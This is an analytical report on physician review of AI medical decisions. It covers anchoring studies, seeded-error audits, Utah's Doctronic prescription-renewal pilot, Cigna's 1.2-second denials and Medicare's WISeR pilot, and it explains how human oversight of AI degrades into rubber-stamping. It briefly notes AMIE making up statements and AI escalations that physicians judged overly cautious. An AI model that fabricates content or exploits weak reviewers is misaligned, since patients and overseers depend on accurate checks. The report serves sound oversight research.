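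Psychologists call this anchoring, and one way to measure it is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate)/(AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the physician ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate completely. If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so if the pathologist's first estimate was right, the revised estimate makes an unsuitable sample look suitable. The laboratory may then run the test and miss a mutation.

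In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's predictions. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's predictions nearly as much weight as their own first estimates. This improved their performance overall, because the predictions were generally good. But in 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% line moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction.

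The 7% is a share of all AI-assisted assessments, including the many in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so it looks small beside the results of the other experiments. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the rate of harm from adopting the AI's errors was only 0.2%, also as a share of all AI-assisted assessments. Calculated the same way, the rate for Chanda's physicians would be 2.3% (17 of 736), although they gave up a correct answer in 35% of the cases where the AI contradicted it with a wrong one. The 35% is more relevant to pre-issuance review, which is meant to stop the AI's errors.

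### Omissions

Anchoring is worse when the AI has left something out. Suppose an AI system asks a patient about fainting and wrongly records "none". A physician who reads that may doubt it and call the patient. If the AI never asks about fainting, nothing in the file looks wrong. To catch the error, the physician has to notice unprompted that the question is missing and take the time to ask it.

An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews found a similar problem in breast screening. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They presumably thought unmarked areas needed less attention. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included more AI errors than readers would see in a clinic.

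In Biro's experiment, the errors in the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts were also omissions. Each reply could have been polite, fluent and accurate about minor illness and still failed to tell the patient that they needed urgent care.

### Time pressure and effort

A physician in a hurry can save time by checking only whether the AI's conclusion sounds reasonable and skipping the records behind it. Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by setting a time limit for half of the images. Experts didn't abandon correct judgements for wrong ones more often under the limit, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. They also gave the AI's predictions more weight. In earlier studies outside medicine, time pressure made people rely on automation more in some tasks and less in others.

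People can also skip checking because it takes too much effort, even when they have no deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

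Reviewers could therefore catch fewer of the AI's errors if the interface lets them approve a decision with one click but requires a written explanation for every objection. The explanations are useful to the regulator, so a better design might keep them and also require a short written reason for some approvals.

### Why a better AI can be harder to check

Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. Some of the clearest evidence comes from cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. In one experiment, groups in Boston and South Wales looked at images of cells. Sometimes half of the images were abnormal, and sometimes only 2% or 5% were. The Boston group missed 17% of the abnormal images when they were common and 30% when they were rare. In South Wales, the share rose from 27% to 42%. (The two groups saw different images, so their results can't be compared with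 each other.)

The same thing seems to happen in real clinics. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

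Evans and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to a change in how much evidence people require. When disease is rare, people need stronger evidence before they call something abnormal, and they stop searching sooner. False alarms usually fall for the same reason. In the mammogram study, the false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance. Biro and colleagues suggested that vigilance may have declined in their study because most of the drafts were sound, but laboratory studies have found the effect even when people can look at each image for as long as they want.

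If the same is true of AI errors, reviewers will catch a smaller share of them as the AI improves. In the table's hypothetical example, the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, reviewer sensitivity falls from 60% to 40%, and each review takes three minutes. The drop in sensitivity is slightly larger than the one in the mammogram study.

| Per 10,000 decisions | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong decisions** | 500 | 100 |
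| **Reviewer sensitivity** | 60% | 40% |
| **Errors caught before issue** | 300 | 40 |
| **Errors that reach patients** | 200 | 60 |
| **Physician hours per error caught** | 1.7 | 12.5 |

Patients are still much safer with the better AI, but review now costs seven times as much per error caught. It can also mislead regulators. If they assumed that sensitivity was still 60%, they would estimate from the 40 errors caught that there were about 67 in total, when there were 100.

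There is some direct evidence that this happens with AI advice. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for target letters with help from a mock AI model that drew boxes around possible targets. As the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter, apparently because they had stopped looking carefully at what was inside.

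### Google's test of physician oversight

Most of these experiments tested how physicians responded to a single AI answer. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a whole consultation, in which the AI interviewed the patient and a physician had to approve the plan. The Google researchers used a version of the company's medical AI system, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), with added restrictions.

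This "guardrailed" AMIE asked about symptoms and medical history by text message, but it wasn't allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or individual advice. A second AI program checked each reply for forbidden advice before the patient saw it. AMIE then wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A primary care physician read the note and message alongside the full transcript and could edit any part of them. The physician then either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

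The researchers wrote 60 cases and had actors play the patients. Each case went to AMIE and to two comparison groups working under the same restrictions: 20 early-career primary care physicians, and a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. The 20 overseeing physicians were more experienced and didn't know who had conducted each interview. A separate panel of physicians rated the results.

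AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. AMIE also asked about more of the warning symptoms the researchers considered important. After oversight, the panel rated the overall quality of AMIE's consultations higher than either human group's. The overseeing physicians accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases.

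The physicians' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. They also tended to worsen its choice of tests, but improved its follow-up plans. In 43.3% of cases, the panel thought the physician had failed to edit the patient message appropriately. But the physicians were consistently able to correct statements that AMIE had made up.

When an AI is more accurate than its reviewer, the reviewer has more chances to spoil a correct decision than to fix a wrong one. In Chanda's results, physicians who started with a wrong answer changed it only 64% of the time when the AI was right. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

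The AMIE edits call for some caution because the panel and the overseeing physicians may have had different ideas of a good note. Vedadi and colleagues say that some edits seemed to serve billing or record-keeping, which the panel had no reason to reward. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the pattern, since a very good draft has more room to get worse than to improve.

Overseeing AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so differences between the studies may account for some of the saving. If the figure is right, a physician could oversee five patients in the time it takes to treat three. That is useful, but a company could expect to save much more time by reviewing a 10% sample. The physicians also found the work demanding, partly because AMIE wrote longer notes than the human clinicians did.

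The study doesn't measure what share of AI errors physicians catch, because the researchers didn't seed errors. Patient actors also make an interview easier than it would be in a clinic. An actor follows a script based on a correct diagnosis and has learned which symptoms to report, while real patients forget medicines, misunderstand questions and sometimes have several problems at once. The overseeing physicians had no other medical records to check, few ways to contact the patient and no special training for the task. They might do better with better tools and practice, but real patients would make the task harder.

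### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One way to reduce anchoring is to have the physician decide before seeing the AI's decision. For a prescription renewal, the physician would first read the patient's answers and pharmacy history and decide whether to renew.

Physicians who record their own answer first can still be misled by the AI. Chanda's participants all did so, yet they gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so it's unclear how much worse such a group would have done. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with ordinary resources, which suggests that the order isn't decisive for average performance, but averages can hide what happens when the AI is wrong.

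Physicians' recorded first answers provide a concordance rate that the AI's recommendations haven't influenced, even if the physicians later change their minds. Comparing first and final answers shows how often physicians switch from disagreeing with the AI to agreeing with it. A regulator could examine those cases to find out whether the AI persuaded physicians with good evidence.

To make an independent decision, physicians have to work through each case themselves, which would probably use up some of the time saved in the AMIE study. An independent decision also can't fill gaps in the medical history that the AI collected.

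### A second reviewer

Two physicians who each catch a third of errors, as in Biro's experiment, would together catch 56% if their misses were independent. They would catch fewer errors if the second physician trusted the first.

In breast screening, two people often read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a human second reader followed either an AI or a human first reader. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. The second readers were apparently more willing to overrule an AI than a colleague.

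The result is encouraging for human review of AI and suggests that physicians don't always defer to machines. But final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified.

Nolla's acne pilot requires two physicians to approve each of the early prescriptions. The study is a reason to hide each physician's verdict from the other until both have decided, because the second may look less closely after seeing a colleague's approval.

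### Showing how uncertain the AI is

Qazi and colleagues tested warnings in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again put serious errors in the advice for three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three other AI models.

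Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This gain is about half the loss from flawed advice in the first trial, although the two trials used different AI models and can't be compared exactly. The physicians saw both kinds of warning together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

This is the best direct evidence for any of the remedies, but the remedy depends on the other AI models detecting the error. The earlier evidence on automated reviewers showed that AI models often overlook the same errors, particularly omissions. If all three models overlooked the same omission, the physician would see a green light beside it, which might make the physician less careful than no light at all. This would be worth testing with seeded errors that the rating models are known to miss.

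Explanations are a weaker safeguard than warnings because they can make a wrong answer more convincing. In addition to Jabbour's and Chanda's results, *AI Consilium* describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which AI-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though many of the explanations contained errors. A general warning that the AI can be wrong may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a benefit in a simulated medical task, but the participants weren't medical experts.

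### Seeding errors in everyday review

Evans and colleagues suggested using their method to audit radiologists routinely. They gave the inserted mammograms fictitious names and matching histories, and kept them out of the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. None reported recognising an inserted case before then.

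A prescribing pilot could do the same with invented patients, as long as the software stopped their prescriptions from reaching a pharmacy. Adding one seeded error for every 50 real cases would put 25 among Doctronic's first 1,250 reviews, enough for only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. With 100 seeded errors, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. Physicians would need only five hours to read those 100 cases, but at one in 50 they would also have to review 5,000 real cases to see them all.

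The seeded errors have to resemble the AI's real ones. If they are mostly wrong doses and obvious drug interactions, reviewers will score high, but their scores will be poor evidence of whether they can notice a question the AI failed to ask. The audit should include omissions and report the results for them separately.

Seeding might also keep reviewers alert. In laboratory searches, researchers have changed people's performance on rare targets by first showing them a burst of images in which targets are common. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberate AI errors in clinicians' training. Evans and colleagues thought it was still unclear whether a practical change in the clinic could reduce misses.

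These two uses conflict. Reviewers who see a seeded error in every tenth case may catch more real errors, but their score applies only while seeding continues at that rate. If the company stops seeding after the pilot, sensitivity could fall without anyone noticing. Permanently seeding a small number of errors would give a more accurate estimate.

### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

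Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts Biro's physicians reviewed, 30% of the test suggestions shown to Dratsch's radiologists and half of the flawed set given to Qazi's physicians. A prescribing system that was wrong this often would be unfit for use. If errors are harder to notice when they are rarer, physicians in a real pilot could miss more than the participants in these experiments did. In the mammogram study, which is the most direct comparison, radiologists missed two and a half times as many of the same cancers at work as in the laboratory.

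Other differences may have led physicians to catch fewer errors in the simulations than they would in practice. No patient was at risk, and physicians who knew this may have checked less carefully. They were often working with an unfamiliar system and without a patient's full records. Researchers also choose seeded errors that are difficult enough to be interesting, and an AI's ordinary mistakes could be more obvious.

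Physicians seem to be more selective about AI drafts in everyday work than in Biro's simulation, where over a third of them sent each faulty draft unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials of AI-drafted patient messages used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of drafts.

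Low use of AI-drafted messages doesn't mean clinicians are catching dangerous errors, because they may reject a draft for being too long or sounding unlike them. They can ignore a draft and write their own message, whereas a physician reviewing an AI prescription has to approve or reject the decision itself. High sign-off rates don't show how many of the approved decisions were wrong.

None of these experiments tested prescription renewals. Some parts of a renewal should be easier to check than a diagnosis, such as whether the dose matches the last prescription. But reviewers also have to notice when the AI failed to ask a question it should have asked, which is the kind of omission that physicians missed most often in Biro's experiment. Reviewers in Utah's pilots could catch well over or well under 60% of errors, and the most practical way to find out is to seed errors in the pilots.

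## Review before issue in practice, in Utah and at health insurers

Physicians in Utah have been checking Doctronic's renewals before issue since the pilot launched in January 2026, and in May the state published results from the first five months. Health insurers have used the same arrangement for longer, because state laws and Medicare rules often require a clinician to sign a denial that software has proposed. Doctors at one large insurer reportedly signed denials so quickly that they can't have read the cases.

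### Results from Doctronic's first five months

Fierce Healthcare reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The table shows the state's percentages scaled to 1,000 requests, assuming that the verdicts on clinical escalations apply to all escalations.

| Outcome | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
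| First physician wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither physician accepted the renewal as it stood | 22 |
| **AI escalated the request** | 280 |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The AI seems to sort requests fairly well. The first physician wanted more information about 9% of the renewals it recommended and agreed with 69% of its escalations. Physicians thought 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more attention, and the AI had escalated 193 of those (75%). The other 65, which the AI recommended renewing, matter most for the later phases, when such renewals would go straight to a pharmacy. Since the physicians were reviewing decisions the AI had already made, they may have agreed with some of them out of deference.

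Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If physicians agreed with 91 of 100 recommendations, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 84% to 95%. With 250 recommendations, the range would be 87% to 94%. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said many patients came back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so there are fewer medical histories than renewals, and these ranges may be too narrow.

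### How second readings raised agreement from 91% to 97%

When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician read the case and usually thought the request was unnecessary. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician accepts it, agreement rises from 91% to 97%. Fierce Healthcare attributes the difference to expected disagreement between reviewers, which probably explains part of it.

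But this procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician reviews only the renewals the first physician didn't approve. If the second physician had decided each of those by coin toss, agreement would still have risen to 95.5%.

A fairer test would also have second physicians review the renewals that first physicians approved. If second physicians were as strict as the first, they would object to 9% of all recommendations. They shared the first physician's objection in 3% of all recommendations, so the other 6% would be ones the first physician had approved. Both physicians would then accept only 85% of the AI's recommendations.

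On the same assumption, two physicians would agree with each other 88% of the time, close to the 91% rate at which they agreed with the AI. This is consistent with the state's claim that reviewers agree with the system about as often as with one another, but second readings of disagreements can't confirm it. A second physician could check it by reading 100 randomly chosen approvals without knowing the first verdict, which would take about five hours at three minutes each.

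Doctronic's contract doesn't set a minimum agreement rate, but Utah's other pilots do. Nolla needs at least 95%, and Legion needs more than 98% in its first phase. Doctronic's 91% would miss both minimums, and its 97% would meet Nolla's but not Legion's. The comparison is rough because the companies treat different conditions, and asking for a laboratory result is a milder objection than refusing a renewal.

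Second readings could also make Legion's test much easier to pass. Suppose physicians initially disagree with 6% of a system's decisions, and second readings resolve two thirds of those disagreements in the system's favor, as they did for Doctronic. The measured disagreement rate would fall to 2%, and the chance of passing would rise from less than 0.1% to 44% without any change to the system. Regulators should decide whose verdict counts before the first case is reviewed.

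### What agreement with physicians leaves out

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They asked for more information about roughly one in 11 recommended renewals, so they evidently weren't approving everything. But they worked from the AI's file, so the 91% could include cases like the earlier metformin example.

The published percentages also don't measure what happened to patients. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, although outside testers had identified possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. This is mildly reassuring, but people report a harm only if they suspect its cause, and a patient who falls at home because of low blood pressure might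 never connect the fall with a prescription renewal.

Follow-up would be especially useful while physicians still review every renewal. In this phase, the AI and a physician have both approved any renewed drug that harms a patient, so follow-up could reveal errors that concordance, the agreement between the two, counts as successes. Suppose staff called 300 patients one month after their renewals and checked recent laboratory results for those who consented. If they found no harm, and their checks were good enough to detect it, they could rule out a rate of harm above about 1%.

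The office also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. It had only anecdotes, such as reports that patients liked being able to use the service at any hour or in several languages.

### The dispute with the licensing board

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned about the pilot after the system was live. Its chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, said the state had essentially told members "you don't have a say in it", according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). On 20 April, 11 of the 14 board members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot and have medical professionals review every future proposal before launch.

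The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office refused the next day. They mainly argued that a physician reviewed every refill, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also said that several medical professionals had examined the pilot beforehand and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They objected, too, that board members should have drafted the letter in a public meeting.

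That is a reasonable answer to a demand for immediate suspension if the physicians catch serious errors, but the state hadn't measured whether they did. It has little bearing on the later phases, in which the AI would send renewals to pharmacies by itself. In its letter, the board argues that every refill requires a physician's judgement, so a successful first phase might not satisfy its members.

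The American College of Physicians focused on those later phases in a letter to the board on 25 June. It acknowledged the staged plan but objected to the goal of removing physician approval. State officials considered the disagreements mild and the system cautious, but the college said that the renewals on which physicians wanted more information showed why physicians should stay involved.

Both interpretations fit the 9% figure. If the missing information would have supported nearly all of those renewals, the reviewers were mostly delaying sound prescriptions. If it would have changed the decision on one in five, almost 2% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, or about 13 in every 1,000 requests. Utah could settle much of the argument by publishing what the physicians found when they got the information they had asked for.

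The college also wants evaluators to check whether the system misses clinically significant problems, wrongly denies refills, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. Utah has started an independent evaluation and added third-party validation of Doctronic's data, according to the State of Utah's slides for the board. The validation might only confirm that Doctronic counted its agreements correctly, while an evaluator who obtained patients' clinic records could also find errors that the company's physicians missed.

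Relations with the board have improved somewhat. The AI office set up a joint working group with the board and asked it to help judge about 40 new proposals. A new advisory group includes Michelle Mello, who has published criticism of the pilot. HealthDay reported that Nolla, unlike Doctronic, met the board before its pilot was approved.

### Whether the AI should need the patient's medical record

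Critics of the pilot also objected that the AI could approve renewals without seeing a patient's electronic health record. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three ways to respond:

- Require Doctronic to obtain the record, or have the patient agree to a free telehealth appointment, before the AI can renew anything.
- Require Doctronic to recommend these steps and to ask patients who decline for their reasons.
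- Leave the pilot as it was.

The office recommended the middle option. It argued that a strict requirement would exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also argued that a strict requirement would improve safety only modestly, because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring and physicians were reviewing every renewal.

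The concern about access is persuasive, but the safety argument is weaker. The memorandum itself mentions creatinine tests for metformin, which is on Doctronic's list. It also proposes requiring current laboratory results on file before the AI renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. These precautions are sensible but hard to reconcile with the claim that the list has no drugs of this kind.

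Physician review is also a poor substitute for the record, and review before issue will end if the pilot advances. The office could instead require records only when it moves a drug into the next phase. This would preserve access for now without assuming that physicians will always review prescriptions before issue.

The recommended policy would make it possible to measure how often missing information affects renewals. When a patient shares their record, a physician could decide on the renewal from the AI's file, then open the record and decide again. If the record changed none of 300 decisions, missing information would probably affect fewer than 1% of renewals for similar patients. If it changed 15, the rate would be about 5%, and the office would have a strong reason to require records. Patients who share their records may be healthier or better organised than those who refuse, so the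 result might not apply to those who refuse.

The memorandum also found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The state's slides list clearer liability terms among the later improvements.

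### The pilot's phase as of December 2026

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* describes the company's system as the only AI in the United States with authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". The agreement allows this in later phases, but the pilot hadn't reached them by October 2026. Physicians still had to approve every recommended renewal before it went to a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The state doesn't appear to have announced a change since, so physicians were probably still reviewing Doctronic's renewals before issue in early December.

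In July the company had expected to move to fully automated refills soon, ABC News reported. It's unclear why that took longer. Few drug groups may have reached 250 prescriptions, or the state may have wanted better results. The contract's 12-month term runs from signing, and sources differ on the date. The Utah Medical Licensing Board dates the agreement to 6 January 2026, so the first term would run into January 2027. If the term began with the October 2025 signatures, the pilot would already be in the one extension the contract allows.

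Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check a 10% sample in the next phase, which conflicts with the contract and the state's April letter. The contract and letter are better evidence of the current rule, unless the state has changed it again. Finding no errors in a 10% sample of the next 1,000 decisions would rule out only error rates above 3%, whereas finding none in a physician review of all 1,000 would rule out rates above 0.3%.

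### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

A doctor who has to approve denials proposed by an insurer's software is doing a kind of review before issue. The volume can be far higher than in Utah. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described a Cigna system called PxDx, which compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair wasn't on the insurer's list of accepted combinations, the system sent the claim to a Cigna doctor for denial.

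Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said they could submit 50 denials in about 10 seconds without opening the patients' files.

Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At three minutes each, it would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one physician. An insurer can therefore save a great deal by making the review a formality, and it saves more as the number of claims grows.

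Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx sped up payment for routine tests and procedures by automatically approving correctly coded claims. It also said the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment, and that the system used simple code matching rather than AI.

Some of this defence is fair. A patient who has already had a blood test faces a bill rather than a delay in treatment, and a doctor may add little when a claim simply has the wrong code. But mismatched codes don't prove that a particular patient didn't need the test. A doctor's review is supposed to find the patients who did need it, and nobody can look for them in 1.2 seconds. If an insurer thinks the rule needs no medical judgement, it could ask regulators to let software issue the denials, and it could tell patients that software issued them.

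### California's SB 1120

Under California's Senate Bill 1120, a 2024 law that took effect in January 2025, an AI system, algorithm or other software tool may not deny, delay or modify care on the grounds that the care isn't medically necessary. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, and they must first consider the patient's clinical history, the patient's individual circumstances and the requesting provider's recommendation.

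Because the law covers algorithms and other software, an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its system is too simple to count as AI. The law also lets state regulators inspect the tools. But it sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could technically comply by having a physician approve denials in bulk. To enforce the requirement, regulators would need evidence of what the physicians did before signing.

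Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that other states have also passed laws that push insurers to show that AI supports human judgement in these reviews rather than replaces it.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US government's insurance program mainly for people over 65, has traditionally paid for most procedures without advance approval. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, introduced advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states through a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. CMS hired private companies to evaluate the requests and encouraged them to use AI. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial.

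The safeguard covers denials but not approvals, which makes sense if the main danger is that patients will go without care they need. In Utah, the more obvious danger is that a patient will get a prescription they shouldn't have.

Early results vary a lot between companies. In Texas, Cohere Health approved 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. More than half of the requests that weren't approved at first were therefore approved after physician review. Some may have been approved because doctors sent more documents, but the reviewing physicians don't appear to sign whatever the software proposes.

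In Washington State, Virtix Health denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to records the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained by suing CMS. Virtix and one other company together denied more than 20,000 requests. The companies handle different states and perhaps different mixes of procedures, so Virtix could have received more inappropriate requests. But CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". Both companies were under the same rule about clinician review, so the rule alone evidently doesn't produce consistent decisions.

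### Backlogs and payment for denials

Review before issue makes everyone wait when the reviewers fall behind. In February, 459 requests were waiting for a decision letter from Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor. Some were 23 days old, although the company was supposed to decide within three. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, staff said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be finished in about two.

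One patient, Edgerly, couldn't leave home or drive because of back pain. He received approval for a spinal injection more than seven weeks after applying, and only after his provider appealed a denial, according to the office of Sen. Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the pilot. A single case can't show how often this happens, but a delay like his wouldn't appear in the denial rate, because the request counts as approved in the end.

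A contractor can also clear its queue by approving everything. After CMS refused to delay the start, Innovaccer, which handles Ohio, told the agency before launch that it would automatically approve all requests until its software was ready. So when a company lacks the capacity to review requests, patients may face long delays or the review may not happen.

Use of the procedures fell in the pilot's first six months, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country and found that monthly visits for epidural steroid injections, a treatment for back pain, fell by 15.0%, and visits for the other procedures fell by 19.5%. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they couldn't yet tell whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary. The drop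 also includes any patients whose doctors never requested authorization, and clinicians who review denials don't see those cases.

The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they deny a request, but nothing if the provider gets the denial reversed on resubmission or appeal, according to CMS. Low quality scores reduce their payments by only 5 to 10%, EFF reported. Suppose a company raises its denials from 1,000 to 1,200, all worth the same amount, and providers get 50 of the extra ones reversed. The company is paid for 1,150 denials. Even after a 10% quality penalty, it earns as much as it would for 1,035, slightly more than it earned for the original 1,000.

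Audits and resubmissions counter the companies' incentive to deny requests. CMS audits their decisions and can end a contract if too many are inaccurate, according to Mondaq's *CMS Releases FAQ Discussing New WISeR Model*. Providers may resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company pays to process it each time. In Utah, Doctronic has the opposite incentive, because it gains if the system approves more renewals. In both cases, the clinicians who review the AI's decisions work for a company with an interest in the result.

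From June 2026, WISeR could also exempt providers from review for one year if their average approval rate is at least 80%, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*. This resembles Utah's acceptance thresholds, except that it tests the doctors who send requests. A doctor whose requests would have an 85% approval rate with one reviewing company might fall below 80% with a stricter one and still need permission for the same kind of care.

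The pilot was still running in late 2026. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it, and a House proposal to withdraw its funding stalled. CMS still plans to add more services, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

### Signs that a physician really reviewed the case

EFF argues that clinician sign-off protects patients only if reviewers have enough time to evaluate each request and the authority to overrule the AI. A regulator can check some of this from ordinary records.

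Review time is the easiest thing to measure. An average of 1.2 seconds per case is too short for real review, but an average of three minutes doesn't prove that the physician reviewed the cases, because a file can stay open while the physician does something else. An average can also hide very short reviews. If a physician spends 10 minutes on each of 10 cases and one second on each of the next 90, the average is about a minute. Regulators should look at the shortest reviews and at decisions submitted in batches, and ask which records the physician opened.

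The rate at which physicians overrule the AI is more informative, especially if the company assigns cases at random. In Doctronic's pilot, first physicians questioned 9% of recommended renewals. A physician who questioned recommendations at that rate would have less than a 1% chance (0.91⁵⁰) of approving 50 random ones in a row. If a physician did approve 50 in a row, a regulator could examine some of those cases. It shouldn't set a quota for objections, though, because physicians could meet it by questioning sound decisions.

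Without a comparison between colleagues, a low rate of objections is hard to interpret. Reviewers who overrule 1 decision in 1,000 might be careless, or the AI might be very good. Seeded errors can distinguish these possibilities. A regulator needs far fewer of them to detect a reviewer who isn't reading than to measure a reviewer's sensitivity precisely. A physician who normally catches 60% of errors has only a 1% chance of missing five independent seeded errors in a row. One who catches a third, as in Biro's experiment, has a 4% chance of missing eight in a row.

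Insurers could use the same method by adding fictitious requests that clearly meet the coverage rules but carry a recommendation to deny. A clinician who signs several of those denials probably isn't checking the requests against the rules.

Appeals are another possible source of evidence. Private Medicare plans reversed 67% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed in 2025, Medicaid plans 47% and plans on the public insurance marketplaces 43%, according to an analysis by the health research group KFF in Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands*. These rates are high for decisions that a clinician may already have reviewed. But new documents can change the answer on appeal, so a reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer was careless.

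Appeals are also rare, and people probably appeal the denials they think they can overturn. Suppose patients appeal 10 of every 100 denials and win 6.7 of those appeals on average. Even if every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld denial was right, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 7% to 97%, because nobody has reconsidered the other 90.

Independent clinicians could narrow that range by reviewing a random sample of denials that nobody appealed, without seeing the original verdict. CMS's audits might provide this if they include such cases. In a letter released in June 2026, lawmakers asked the agency for WISeR's appeal and reversal rates, and for the share of denied requests that Medicare eventually paid (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). They also reported that doctors had waited up to 90 minutes on the phone to discuss a denial with a clinician at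 one of the companies.

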